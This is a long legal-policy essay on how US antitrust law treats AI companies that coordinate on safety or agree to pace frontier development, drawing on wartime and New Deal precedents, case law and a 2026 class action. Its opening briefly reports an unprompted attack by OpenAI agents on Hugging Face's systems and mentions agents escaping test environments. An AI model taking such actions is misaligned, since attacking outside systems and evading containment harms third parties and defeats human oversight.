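# Government-sanctioned coordination among competing firms: the US precedents and their use for AI companies

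## What AI firms want to do together, and why competition law stands in the way

US antitrust law generally requires competing companies to make their business decisions separately. Congress and the executive branch have nonetheless let rivals work together several times since the First World War. They have allowed wartime industry committees, government-supervised voluntary agreements for national defence, and joint research ventures such as SEMATECH, a consortium of American chipmakers formed in the late 1980s. Legal protection varied widely among these arrangements, and courts found that some companies had less of it than they had assumed.

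These precedents matter again because the leading American AI developers want to cooperate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete to build "frontier" models, the most capable AI systems, and their executives now say openly that this competition is moving faster than their safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for alarm. He wrote that AI systems have begun to do much of the work of building their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He also pointed to July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without being asked to. Part of his remedy requires AI companies to act together, which runs into antitrust law.

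### Two kinds of joint conduct

The developers' proposals mix two activities that courts would treat very differently.

Pooled safety work means joint testing, joint research or the exchange of safety findings, with no limit on what each developer builds or releases. For example, a company might work out how its agents escaped a test environment and tell its rivals. Pooled safety work also includes the common measurements and incident-reporting protocols in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, of 21 September 2026.

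A joint slowdown is an agreement among rival developers to delay, cap or pause the training or release of more capable models. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, contains the most developed design from before this year's debate. Felstead (2026) describes how it would work in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops further work on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models. Work resumes once the developers have investigated the danger and met defined safety thresholds. The scheme is meant to make a failed test at one company hold back its competitors' products, and this also creates the legal problem.

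Safety standards can fall on either side of this line. Holland & Knight, a law firm that analysed Amodei's essay, gives the example of a capability checkpoint, under which a model that can break into software by itself at a certain success rate must pass specified alignment tests before its developer trains it further or deploys it. The rule is an internal policy if one company adopts it for itself, but if rivals promise one another to follow it, they have agreed on when their products may reach the market, whatever they call the document.

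### The ban on agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would outlaw much ordinary commerce, so the Supreme Court has long held that it bans only unreasonable restraints. Judges have two main ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable.

Some types of agreement are illegal per se, which means that once a plaintiff proves the agreement existed, the court will not consider any justification for it. Price fixing is the standard example, and others are bid rigging, dividing markets and agreeing to limit output. Courts reserve this treatment for naked restraints, which are limits on competition that serve no wider productive venture.

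Courts judge most other agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition in some market, for instance by raising prices or slowing innovation. The defendants can answer by showing a benefit to competition, such as a product that none of them could have made alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have produced the same benefit. These cases are slow and expensive, but defendants usually win them, so the court's choice of test strongly affects the outcome.

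A limit on competition can also escape per se treatment if it is an ancillary restraint, meaning one that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint venture. For example, two developers might build a shared testing laboratory and promise not to train their own models on each other's confidential results. The promise restricts both developers, but without it neither would give the laboratory its models.

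Under the rule of reason, only benefits to competition count, and public safety is not obviously one of them. This matters more for AI than for most industries. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence outright. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the risks of AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction, but he does not think their lawyers can count on it.

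### Who can sue, and for how much

The Justice Department can enforce section 1 through civil suits or criminal prosecution. A convicted company faces fines of up to $100 million and an individual up to ten years in prison, though in practice prosecutors bring criminal charges only over naked restraints. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can challenge the same conduct under its own statute, which bans unfair methods of competition. State attorneys general can sue under federal law and their states' antitrust laws. Anyone whose business or property is injured by an agreement can also sue, and customers with similar losses commonly do so together as a class. A decision by the federal agencies not to challenge an agreement does not bind the states or private plaintiffs.

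A private plaintiff who wins normally recovers treble damages, three times the proven loss, plus legal fees. Liability is also joint and several, so each participant owes the whole award, not just its own share. If four developers agreed to hold back their next models and a jury put their customers' loss at $1 billion, the award would be $3 billion. If three had already settled for $100 million each, the fourth would owe the remaining $2.7 billion. Under *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), it could not make the others contribute, so even a defendant with a respectable case has reason to settle early.

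Customers would find it hard to prove their damages from a delayed model, since nobody can observe the price or quality of a product that never shipped. This makes large awards harder to win, but it may take years of litigation before a judge rules on the issue. Private plaintiffs already filed a class action on the subject in September 2026.

### Why one firm may slow down alone

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a developer that decides by itself to train more slowly, or to keep a finished model off the market, does not violate it.

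Both leading developers have since done this. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost", as it wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*. In November Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model, the first large stage of building it, by at least six weeks, according to a post by Amodei that the Greek outlet Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος carried in *Anthropic* (2026). David Sacks, who chairs the President's council of science advisers, had told the two companies in September to go ahead because they needed no one's permission, Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reports. That is correct for each company acting alone, but not for two companies that agree on it with each other.

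The developers answer that one company slowing down by itself would achieve little. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued that a pause by one laboratory would change who leads the race without giving society the wider deliberation it lacks, and that a badly designed slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up. OpenAI complains more narrowly that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

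The firms want assurance about one another, and that assurance turns their separate decisions into an agreement. Felstead points out that a pause holds only if the participants commit to it, notify one another, submit to verification and face consequences for defecting, and that a plaintiff could use each of these features to prove the agreement and its terms. Even a public offer to slow down if rivals do the same is hard to describe as acting alone, because it invites an answer. If the rivals accept, a plaintiff will present the offer and the replies together as evidence of an agreement.

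### What the firms and their staff have asked for

The worry about antitrust predates the current alarm. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the laboratories that working with competitors would draw scrutiny from regulators, and quotes an earlier request by Anthropic for official guidance on which safety coordination is allowed. Such guidance would have been enough for much joint safety work, but the requests of 2026 go beyond guidance.

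In Anthropic's June essay, Favaro and Clark wrote that the company expected to slow or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Under their conditions, several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and be able to check one another, with settled rules on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides. Favaro and Clark did not discuss antitrust. Felstead raised it later that month and concluded that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against the plan.

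On 28 July employees of the competing laboratories published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 within about a day. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down at that moment (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

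In his essay of 12 September, Amodei explicitly asked for antitrust relief. He proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to do whether or not others followed. Second, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination among developers "are legally challenging, and will require government support", and in a footnote that Holland & Knight quote, he specified "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". He also asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" the companies' discussions. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) criticizes him for that phrase.

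Commentators disagree about what Amodei wants a waiver for. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes a narrow one, for joint work on safety standards. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes one that would let competitors discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Amodei's essay supports both readings because it puts standards and limits in the same step. A waiver for standards would mostly cover conduct that is probably lawful already, while one for limits would permit something close to the core of what section 1 forbids.

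Altman replied the same day in a post that Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reproduces. He agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, but he did not ask for a waiver. OpenAI's conduct suggests that it does not think it needs one to start cooperating. Three days later, its head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been working together on safety for several weeks, according to Yildirim (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*. Amodei's position is similar. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" while legislation slowly advances. Neither Altman nor Amodei has shown that rivals could safely agree on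 limits before the government acts.

By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had both moved towards common rules for the whole industry. OpenAI proposed evolving limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards at successive capability thresholds. It would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and it published its own figures despite their commercial sensitivity. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead outlined legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model to improve its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

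### Four strengths of official protection

"Waiver" can refer to any of the four main kinds of legal protection the government has given cooperating rivals. A company with one kind may still be sued by plaintiffs whom another kind would have blocked. The table lists the four from strongest to weakest.

| Protection | What it does for a company | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Bars liability outright for the approved conduct | A 1942 statute barred antitrust suits over acts that the chairman of the War Production Board had requested and certified as necessary to the war |
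| Antitrust defence | Lets the company escape liability if it proves that it met the statute's conditions | Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, for voluntary agreements that the government approves and supervises |
| Lighter standard with lower damages | Guarantees the rule of reason and, for ventures that notify the government, limits damages to the actual loss | The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), under which SEMATECH registered |
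| Statement of enforcement intent | Tells the company whether an agency now expects to challenge the conduct | The 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the FTC on sharing cybersecurity information |

Immunity should end a case near the start. A company that relies on a defence carries the burden of proof, so it must keep records good enough to show, perhaps years later, that what it did fell within what the government approved. Under the NCRPA a company can still lose, but it owes only a third of the usual damages. A statement of enforcement intent leaves state attorneys general and private plaintiffs free to sue, and its subject may be narrow. The 2014 statement dealt with technical data about threats, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the statement does not necessarily settle questions about the pace of AI development or the timing of releases.

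Another approach is legislation of the sort Amodei outlined in November. Felstead observes that a statute requiring every frontier developer to stop at a given capability threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal command are not conspiring with one another. He considers such a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

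## Sorting the plan: joint slowdown and pooled safety work under ordinary antitrust law

A developer needs a waiver only for conduct that antitrust law would otherwise condemn, so its lawyers first work out how a court would treat the plan without one. They look for an agreement between rivals and, if they find one, ask what it limits. Exchanging safety test results leaves both companies free to build and sell what they like, but a promise to stop training does not. The lawyers then check whether the limit supports a joint project that produces something useful, because this largely decides whether a court would consider any justification.

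### Limits on output

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court struck down a National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) plan that capped how many college football games television networks could show and how often each team could appear. The Court called restrictions on price and output "the paradigmatic examples" of what the Sherman Act prohibits, and said that courts ordinarily condemn them per se. It judged the NCAA's plan under the rule of reason instead, because colleges cannot stage football games at all without agreeing on some things, such as the size of the field and the number of players. The plan still failed. It had raised prices and reduced the number of games on television, and the Court did not believe that it kept the teams evenly matched.

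A joint slowdown is on its face an agreement to supply less. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sees a considerable risk that a court would apply the per se rule to it. The developers could answer that a pause delays improvements but does not reduce the number of subscriptions anyone can buy, and that courts have seldom judged agreements about the speed of research.

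Felstead suggests that judges may decline to apply the per se rule to an arrangement they have little experience with. He cites *NCAA*, but the Court said in that case that inexperience was not its reason for declining to apply the rule. Two years earlier, in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society*, it had applied the rule to doctors who agreed on maximum fees, even though courts had seldom applied it to health care. AI developers would therefore have to show that their kind of agreement is unfamiliar, not just that their industry is new.

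The developers also cannot avoid the problem by limiting an ingredient instead of a product. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists the ingredients that Amodei has suggested limiting: computing power for training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. When durum wheat ran short, American macaroni makers agreed on a blend that was only half durum. In 1965 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's order against them, partly because the agreement held down the price of durum. A cap on computing power could weaken the developers' competition for chips in the same way.

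### Safety as a justification

The engineers' association in *Professional Engineers* forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The Supreme Court rejected the association's safety argument without asking whether it was true. It held that Congress had already judged competition to produce better goods as well as cheaper ones, and that customers can weigh safety along with price. The Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and said that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

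Later decisions have taken the same position. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington had refused new cases until the city paid them more. They argued higher fees would improve their clients' defence, but the Court held the boycott illegal per se. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the NCAA asked for special treatment because of its social importance, and the Court told it to ask Congress. Holland & Knight conclude that no safety justification is likely to save a pacing agreement once a court has classed it as a naked restraint.

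In *Professional Engineers*, the Court did accept that a profession's ethical rules may sometimes promote competition. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* builds on this point, citing opinions that would apply the rule of reason to some professional standards that courts would otherwise condemn per se.

*California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999) suggests what kinds of agreement might survive antitrust review. The association restricted its members' advertising of discounts and quality. The Court wanted a fuller inquiry before condemning the restrictions, since they might protect patients from claims they could not check. AI developers could likewise argue that common safety tests, with published results, help customers compare models. The argument is much weaker for a pause, which gives customers nothing to compare. Even engineers, a licensed profession with long-standing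 duties to the public, lost their antitrust case.

### Limits that belong to a joint project

Developers have a better chance if a limit qualifies as an ancillary restraint. In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985), an appliance retailer and a home-improvement retailer wanted to share a new building, and each promised not to sell the other's main products there. Without the shared building, the promise would have looked like an illegal division of the market. A federal appeals court in Chicago applied the rule of reason because the retailers would not have built the store together without that promise, and the store gave customers something new.

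The Justice Department and the FTC used a similar test in their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in 2024. The limit had to be "reasonably related" to a project that combined the companies' efforts efficiently, and "reasonably necessary" to achieve its benefits.

Suppose two AI developers find the same flaw in their models and set up a joint team to repair it. Their lawyers could easily defend a promise not to publish the flaw before both companies have fixed it. They would have more trouble defending a promise to keep both models off the market in the meantime, since each company could decide that for itself. If the companies also promised not to train anything larger, that limit would go well beyond the repair, and a plaintiff would say they had set up the joint team to disguise it. Holland & Knight draws a similar line. It expects a court to view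 rivals that invest together in safety research but set their own development timetables very differently from rivals that set those timetables together.

### Two agreements about cleaner cars

Joint work on safety can also slow safety down. In January 1969, the Justice Department accused General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association of delaying pollution controls in this way. The carmakers had worked together on these controls since the 1950s, sharing research and licensing patents to one another without royalties. The department alleged that they had also agreed that none of them would try to get ahead, planned to introduce new devices on a common date, and repeatedly tried to postpone that date. They told California, for example, that they could not fit exhaust controls before their 1967 models, but they fitted them to their 1966 models after the state approved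 devices from outside suppliers.

The companies settled *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* that October, before trial, through a consent decree, a court order to which both sides agree. They admitted nothing, but they accepted a ban on conspiring to hold back pollution controls and on exchanging confidential information about them, and they had to license their patents to others royalty-free. The decree is weak precedent because no judge ruled on the allegations, but it shows how prosecutors may view a pool in which no member has a reason to be first.

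Private suits followed. In one, a federal appeals court held in 1973 that farmers could not recover damages for crops harmed by smog, because the farmers were outside the market in which the carmakers had allegedly stopped competing. Bystanders to an AI accident could face the same obstacle if developers conspired to hold back safeguards. Subscribers who complain that a pause denied them a better model would be less likely to face it, because they bought the product.

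The European Commission decided a similar case in July 2021. BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group had held technical meetings between 2009 and 2014 about cleaning diesel exhaust with AdBlue, a urea solution carried in a separate tank. They agreed on tank sizes and reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue a car would use. The Commission found that they had thereby assured one another that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. It fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the cartel.

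This was the Commission's first cartel decision to rest only on limits to technical development, with no price fixing or market sharing. The Commission also told the carmakers that some of their cooperation was acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the tank, common quality standards for AdBlue and joint work on dosing software. The same rules apply to American developers that sell in Europe, and a US exemption would not bind the Commission.

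AI developers can fairly reply that the carmakers held back safeguards, whereas a pause would hold back the dangerous product while work on safeguards continued. The car cases are more of a warning about pooled safety work than about a pause. If developers adopt common safeguards, each should remain free to use stricter ones, and to use them sooner.

### Four ways to pause

Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a failed test at one developer stops similar work at the others. Developers would stop training and deploying similar models, and would withhold related research. Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on what the developers commit to and with whom. The table lists the scheme's four versions from least to most risky.

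| Version | What makes a developer stop | Antitrust risk on Felstead's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation obliges it to | None, if it is only obeying the law |
| Voluntary pausing | It decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | It has a contract with an outside auditor, which tells it when any participating developer's model fails | Substantial, with an arguable case for the rule of reason |
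| Pausing agreement | It has a contract with its rivals | High, with a real prospect of per se condemnation |

The law must require the pause. Informal encouragement from officials did not protect the oil companies in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), and if a statute merely invited developers to choose their own thresholds, they would still be making an agreement.

Voluntary pausing is safe only while each company decides separately. Companies may watch one another and react. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a judge will dismiss a complaint that alleges only that rivals behaved alike, without facts that suggest an agreement.

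The mutual auditor may not avoid this problem, even though each developer signs only with the auditor. Felstead thinks independent tests with no room for discretion would help the developers argue for the rule of reason, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same proposal, and each could see that the others had received it. The Supreme Court found an agreement among the distributors without proof that they had spoken to one another. Developers that sign identical contracts with one auditor, each knowing that the plan depends on the others, would be in a similar position.

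OpenAI's charter has for years committed it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead observes that OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but would presumably need the rival's consent to assist it, and the charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". Such an agreement might restrict output. However, the charter is so vague about when the promise applies that nobody can say much about the promise's legality until OpenAI tries to carry it out.

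Section 1 plaintiffs often struggle to prove an agreement because cartels hide theirs. The features that make a pause dependable are a legal problem, as Felstead has pointed out, because they would supply that proof. A signed commitment is direct evidence of an agreement. Notices of failed tests would record rivals telling one another when to stop, and verification would show that each company's restraint depended on the others'. Penalties are perhaps the hardest to explain away, since a company acting alone would owe its competitors nothing for changing its mind. Price-fixing cartels need much the same mechanisms. The economist George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that their success depends on detecting secret price cuts.

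Developers could drop these features to reduce their legal risk, but each would then have less reason to believe that the others had stopped. If a judge applies the rule of reason, however, the companies can use a detailed written agreement to show that they limited only certain models, for a limited time.

### The argument that a pause increases output

The best defence of a joint slowdown is that it would benefit competition, the only kind of benefit that counts. A serious AI disaster could destroy services that customers rely on and lead governments to ban the technology. In the worst case, there would be no market left. An agreement that makes disaster less likely may therefore increase the output that customers can expect over time, even though it delays the next model. Suppose a pause reduces the value customers would otherwise get from AI over the next decade by 2%. Customers could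 still expect to gain if the pause cut by more than about two percentage points the chance of a disaster that would wipe out all of that value.

Defenders can also argue that the pause is ancillary to joint safety testing. A developer may be unwilling to disclose a dangerous test result, or to stop and investigate it, if its rivals can use the time to overtake it. A promise to stop together would then make the disclosure possible, much as the promise in *Polk Bros.* made the shared store possible.

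*Professional Engineers* is a serious obstacle to all this. The engineers could also have argued that collapsing bridges reduce output, and the Court refused to consider the argument that competition was making a product dangerous. AI developers can argue that their economic situation is different. A client who hires an engineer has reason to pay for a sound building, while much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people who never bought the product, so competition gives developers too little reason to prevent it. But bad engineering also endangers bystanders, and the association had relied explicitly on public safety.

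Antitrust officials tend to see a gap of this kind as a matter for regulation. David Lawrence, then policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in the podcast *The Antitrust Implications of AI Systems with David Lawrence* (Rozenshtein, Patja and Lawrence, 2024) that competition was the best way to get people the safety and quality they want. He was speaking for himself, and about AI products in general. He cited carmakers such as Volvo, which compete to exceed the legal minimum, but he also accepted that some markets fail and need regulation.

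Even under the rule of reason, the developers would have to persuade a judge that the pause lowered the risk of disaster enough to matter, and experts disagree widely about that risk. The plaintiff would propose less restrictive measures, such as outside evaluators or shared safety research. The developers' motives would also come up, since a pause spares each of them the cost of keeping up with the others. Mistral, a French competitor, has already accused some incumbents of using the debate "to consolidate their market position", The Indian Express reports.

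A bare agreement to pause would probably lose in court. The developers would have a better case for a short pause that starts only when a model fails a joint test and covers only models with the same dangerous capability. No court has ruled on anything like it, though.

### Safety work that developers already share

Pooled safety work is much easier to defend under antitrust law than a joint slowdown, and developers have been doing it for some time. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings. They tested only models that were already public, which Felstead considers a possible shortcoming. Tests on unreleased models could catch problems earlier, but a rival would also learn what was coming and roughly when.

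AI companies also cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It supports independent safety research through a fund, and in March 2025 it announced an agreement among its members to share information. Little is public about how the exchange works.

In April 2026 news emerged that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were also working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to comment on that project but said that his staff monitored the area. This cooperation protects the companies' commercial interests as well as security, so it needs more care than an exchange of test results. The companies can probably tell one another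 how the copying works, but if they agreed to cut off the same customer, a court might treat the agreement as a group boycott.

Felstead lists further possibilities, such as reporting accidents and near misses to one another, sharing computing power for safety tests and jointly building models for evaluations. He thinks courts would probably uphold most of this under the rule of reason, which the NCRPA guarantees to qualifying joint research. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, told the antitrust agencies that coordination on standards and safety testing is often good for competition. Miller likewise believes developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

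The companies can still get into antitrust trouble through what they discuss while working together. Felstead gives the example of two developers that agree on a minimum price for their safest models to pay for safety research. That is price fixing, whatever they do with the money. Two developers would be dividing the market if one agreed to serve only businesses and the other only consumers.

Exchanges of release dates or product plans are less clear-cut, because courts usually judge them under the rule of reason. Companies often reduce the antitrust risk by combining their figures so nobody can identify one firm's data. Lawrence warned in 2024 that AI can now recover the individual figures, and frontier developers are better equipped than most to do it. They would be safer sending raw data to an outside body that passes on only what the safety teams need.

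### The class action of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The subscribers live in Florida and California (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*) and want to represent paying users of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok nationwide. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, makes a single claim under section 1, that the companies agreed to improve their models more slowly.

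*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) describes the public statements that make up most of the alleged agreement. Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour of the essay's publication. Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward. The plaintiffs also rely on the July staff statement and on Lehane's remark that three of the companies had been cooperating for weeks. They say a working group of company representatives has met regularly since July.

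The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. This argument is close to the holding of *Professional Engineers*. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They also do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Such an objection would be hard to sustain, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying, even for laws that would reduce competition, since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961).

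The plaintiffs call the harm a "quality-adjusted overcharge". Subscribers pay partly for a steady supply of better models, so if the companies agree to improve more slowly, customers get less for the same monthly fee. The plaintiffs want treble damages and an injunction. They concede that the slowdown had not yet affected any product on sale, which makes damages difficult. The claim for an injunction is stronger because it requires only a threatened loss.

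The plaintiffs may struggle to prove the agreement. Altman committed OpenAI only to outside evaluators, who do not limit what it builds, and Musk promised nothing in his post. Amodei's request for government help also suggests he did not think the companies were free to agree on limits. But under *Interstate Circuit*, a court can infer an agreement when rivals accept a common invitation, and Altman had said that OpenAI need not "wait for an antitrust exemption" before starting work. The working group's records could matter more than any of the posts. If they show the companies discussed how fast to train or release models, the plaintiffs will have much better evidence.

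As of 3 October, the plaintiffs had served all four companies, but none had responded and the court had not certified a class. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' on 15 October. The first case conference was set for 23 December.

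## Industry committees from 1917 to 1945: what official approval did and did not protect

Companies that want more protection than ordinary antitrust law gives them have often looked to the executive branch. Between 1917 and 1945, during two world wars and a depression, federal officials encouraged rival companies to cooperate on a very large scale. Many of the companies assumed that official approval made their cooperation lawful. Whether it did depended on whether Congress had authorised the approval, whether the right official had given it, and whether it was still in force.

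### The War Industries Board

As the United States prepared to enter the First World War, few officials knew how much steel or leather the country could produce. So Bernard Baruch, a financier who oversaw raw materials for a government advisory commission, turned to the industries. Time's *Economic Front* recounts that, two weeks before war was declared, he had committees of business leaders in place for leather, rubber, steel, wool, oil and several other materials.

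These committees had a conflict of interest because their members advised the government on purchases from their own industries. In August 1917 Congress made it a crime for advisers to promote government contracts in which they had a financial stake. Industries then formed "war service committees", which represented them openly and had no official power. The commodity sections of the War Industries Board, a government body created in July 1917, had the authority to make decisions, and each section handled one material or group of products. But according to Perlego's *War Industries Board*, the sections and the committees usually operated as one in practice.

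The Board was weak until March 1918, when President Wilson made Baruch its chairman and widened his powers. Its main power was control over priority, which meant that a manufacturer that refused to cooperate could lose its supplies of steel, coal or rail transport. Even so, 1914-1918-Online's *War Industries Board* (2014) notes that Baruch had to negotiate with large industries such as steel and motor vehicles rather than just issue decrees. When he wanted fewer passenger cars in the summer of 1918, the carmakers resisted until he threatened their supplies, then agreed to cut production by roughly half for the rest of the year.

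Congress had not exempted any of this from the Sherman Act. The companies relied on the government's reluctance to prosecute them for agreements it had asked them to make. In January 1918 the Justice Department also asked the Supreme Court to postpone several antitrust cases, including one to break up United States Steel, because financing the reorganisation of such large companies would compete with the government's wartime borrowing.

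This protection did not last long after the armistice. In early 1919 the Commerce Department set up an Industrial Board under George Peek, who had served with Baruch, to negotiate prices with major industries. The steel companies agreed on a list of prices with the board, but the federal agency that ran the railways refused to pay them, and Attorney General A. Mitchell Palmer concluded that the arrangement was illegal. The board closed within months. The steel companies had made similar price agreements in 1918, but the war that had justified them was over, and no statute had ever authorized them.

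### The recovery codes

In June 1933, during the Depression, Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act, which let a trade association draft a "code of fair competition" for its industry and ask the President to approve it. The President had to find that the association truly represented the industry and that the code was not designed to promote monopoly or oppress small firms. Anything a company did in compliance with an approved code was exempt from the antitrust laws. The government approved more than 500 codes in two years.

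The first code covered cotton textiles, and it is probably the closest precedent for a joint cap on AI training. American mills had more spindles and looms than they could run at a profit, and many ran them day and night. From July 1933 the code limited most productive machinery to two 40-hour shifts a week. Mill owners also needed permission to install additional machines. The industry's trade association provided the committee that administered the code. In December 1933 and again in the summer of 1934, when unsold cloth had piled up, the committee obtained official approval to cut machine hours temporarily by about 25%.

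The cotton code limited an input, machine time, but let each mill decide what to weave. A cap on computing power would similarly let each developer decide what to train. Without the exemption, the mills would have had little hope of defending their agreement under section 1. They could have presented it partly as a labour measure, since the code also set minimum wages and banned child labour, but prosecutors would still have called it an agreement to produce less.

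Legal permission did not ensure that companies followed the codes. *An Anatomy of a Cartel* (Jason Taylor and Peter Klein, 2008) describes how compliance collapsed in the spring of 1934, after companies learned that the government seldom punished violators. Firms that complied then lost business to those that cheated, and had less reason to keep complying. A lawful AI slowdown would face the same problem if its members could not detect a secret training run or did not expect anyone to act on it.

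The Act expressly barred codes from oppressing small enterprises, but small firms complained that their larger rivals had written the codes. In 1934, a review board under the lawyer Clarence Darrow largely agreed.

The system ended on 27 May 1935 with *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*. Prosecutors had charged the Schechter brothers, poultry wholesalers in Brooklyn, with breaking the live poultry code. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Congress could not give the President power to make law with almost no guidance. It also held that the brothers' local sales lay outside Congress's power over interstate commerce. Courts have since read the commerce power much more broadly, but a statute that let AI developers write binding rules for their industry with little direction from Congress would still invite a challenge over delegation.

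Economists disagree about how much harm the codes did. In *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression* (2004), Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian modelled an economy in which companies could collude if they paid higher wages. They attributed about 60% of the gap between actual output and its long-run trend to these policies, which they argued outlived the codes because the government was slow to resume antitrust enforcement. Gauti Eggertsson reached the opposite conclusion in *Was the New Deal Contractionary?* (2012). In his model, the codes helped recovery because they led people to expect higher prices, which made borrowing and spending more attractive when interest rates were near zero. His argument depends on the unusual conditions of the 1930s and would give little support for companies restricting output today.

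### The oil companies and their "dancing partners"

The petroleum industry also had a code, and its conduct under it led to the most important case on informal government approval. Huge discoveries in East Texas had flooded the market with oil in the early 1930s, and producers pumped much of it in breach of state limits. Small refiners with little storage had to sell their gasoline for whatever they could get, and this "distress" gasoline, as the industry called it, pulled down prices for everyone.

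Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, administered the petroleum code with a board of officials and a committee of oil executives. From April 1934 the code allowed the executives' committee to arrange purchases of surplus gasoline, with the President's approval. Ickes approved four such programmes that year, but they were short-lived because the Justice Department questioned whether they were legal. The oil companies therefore knew that formal approval was available but hard to keep.

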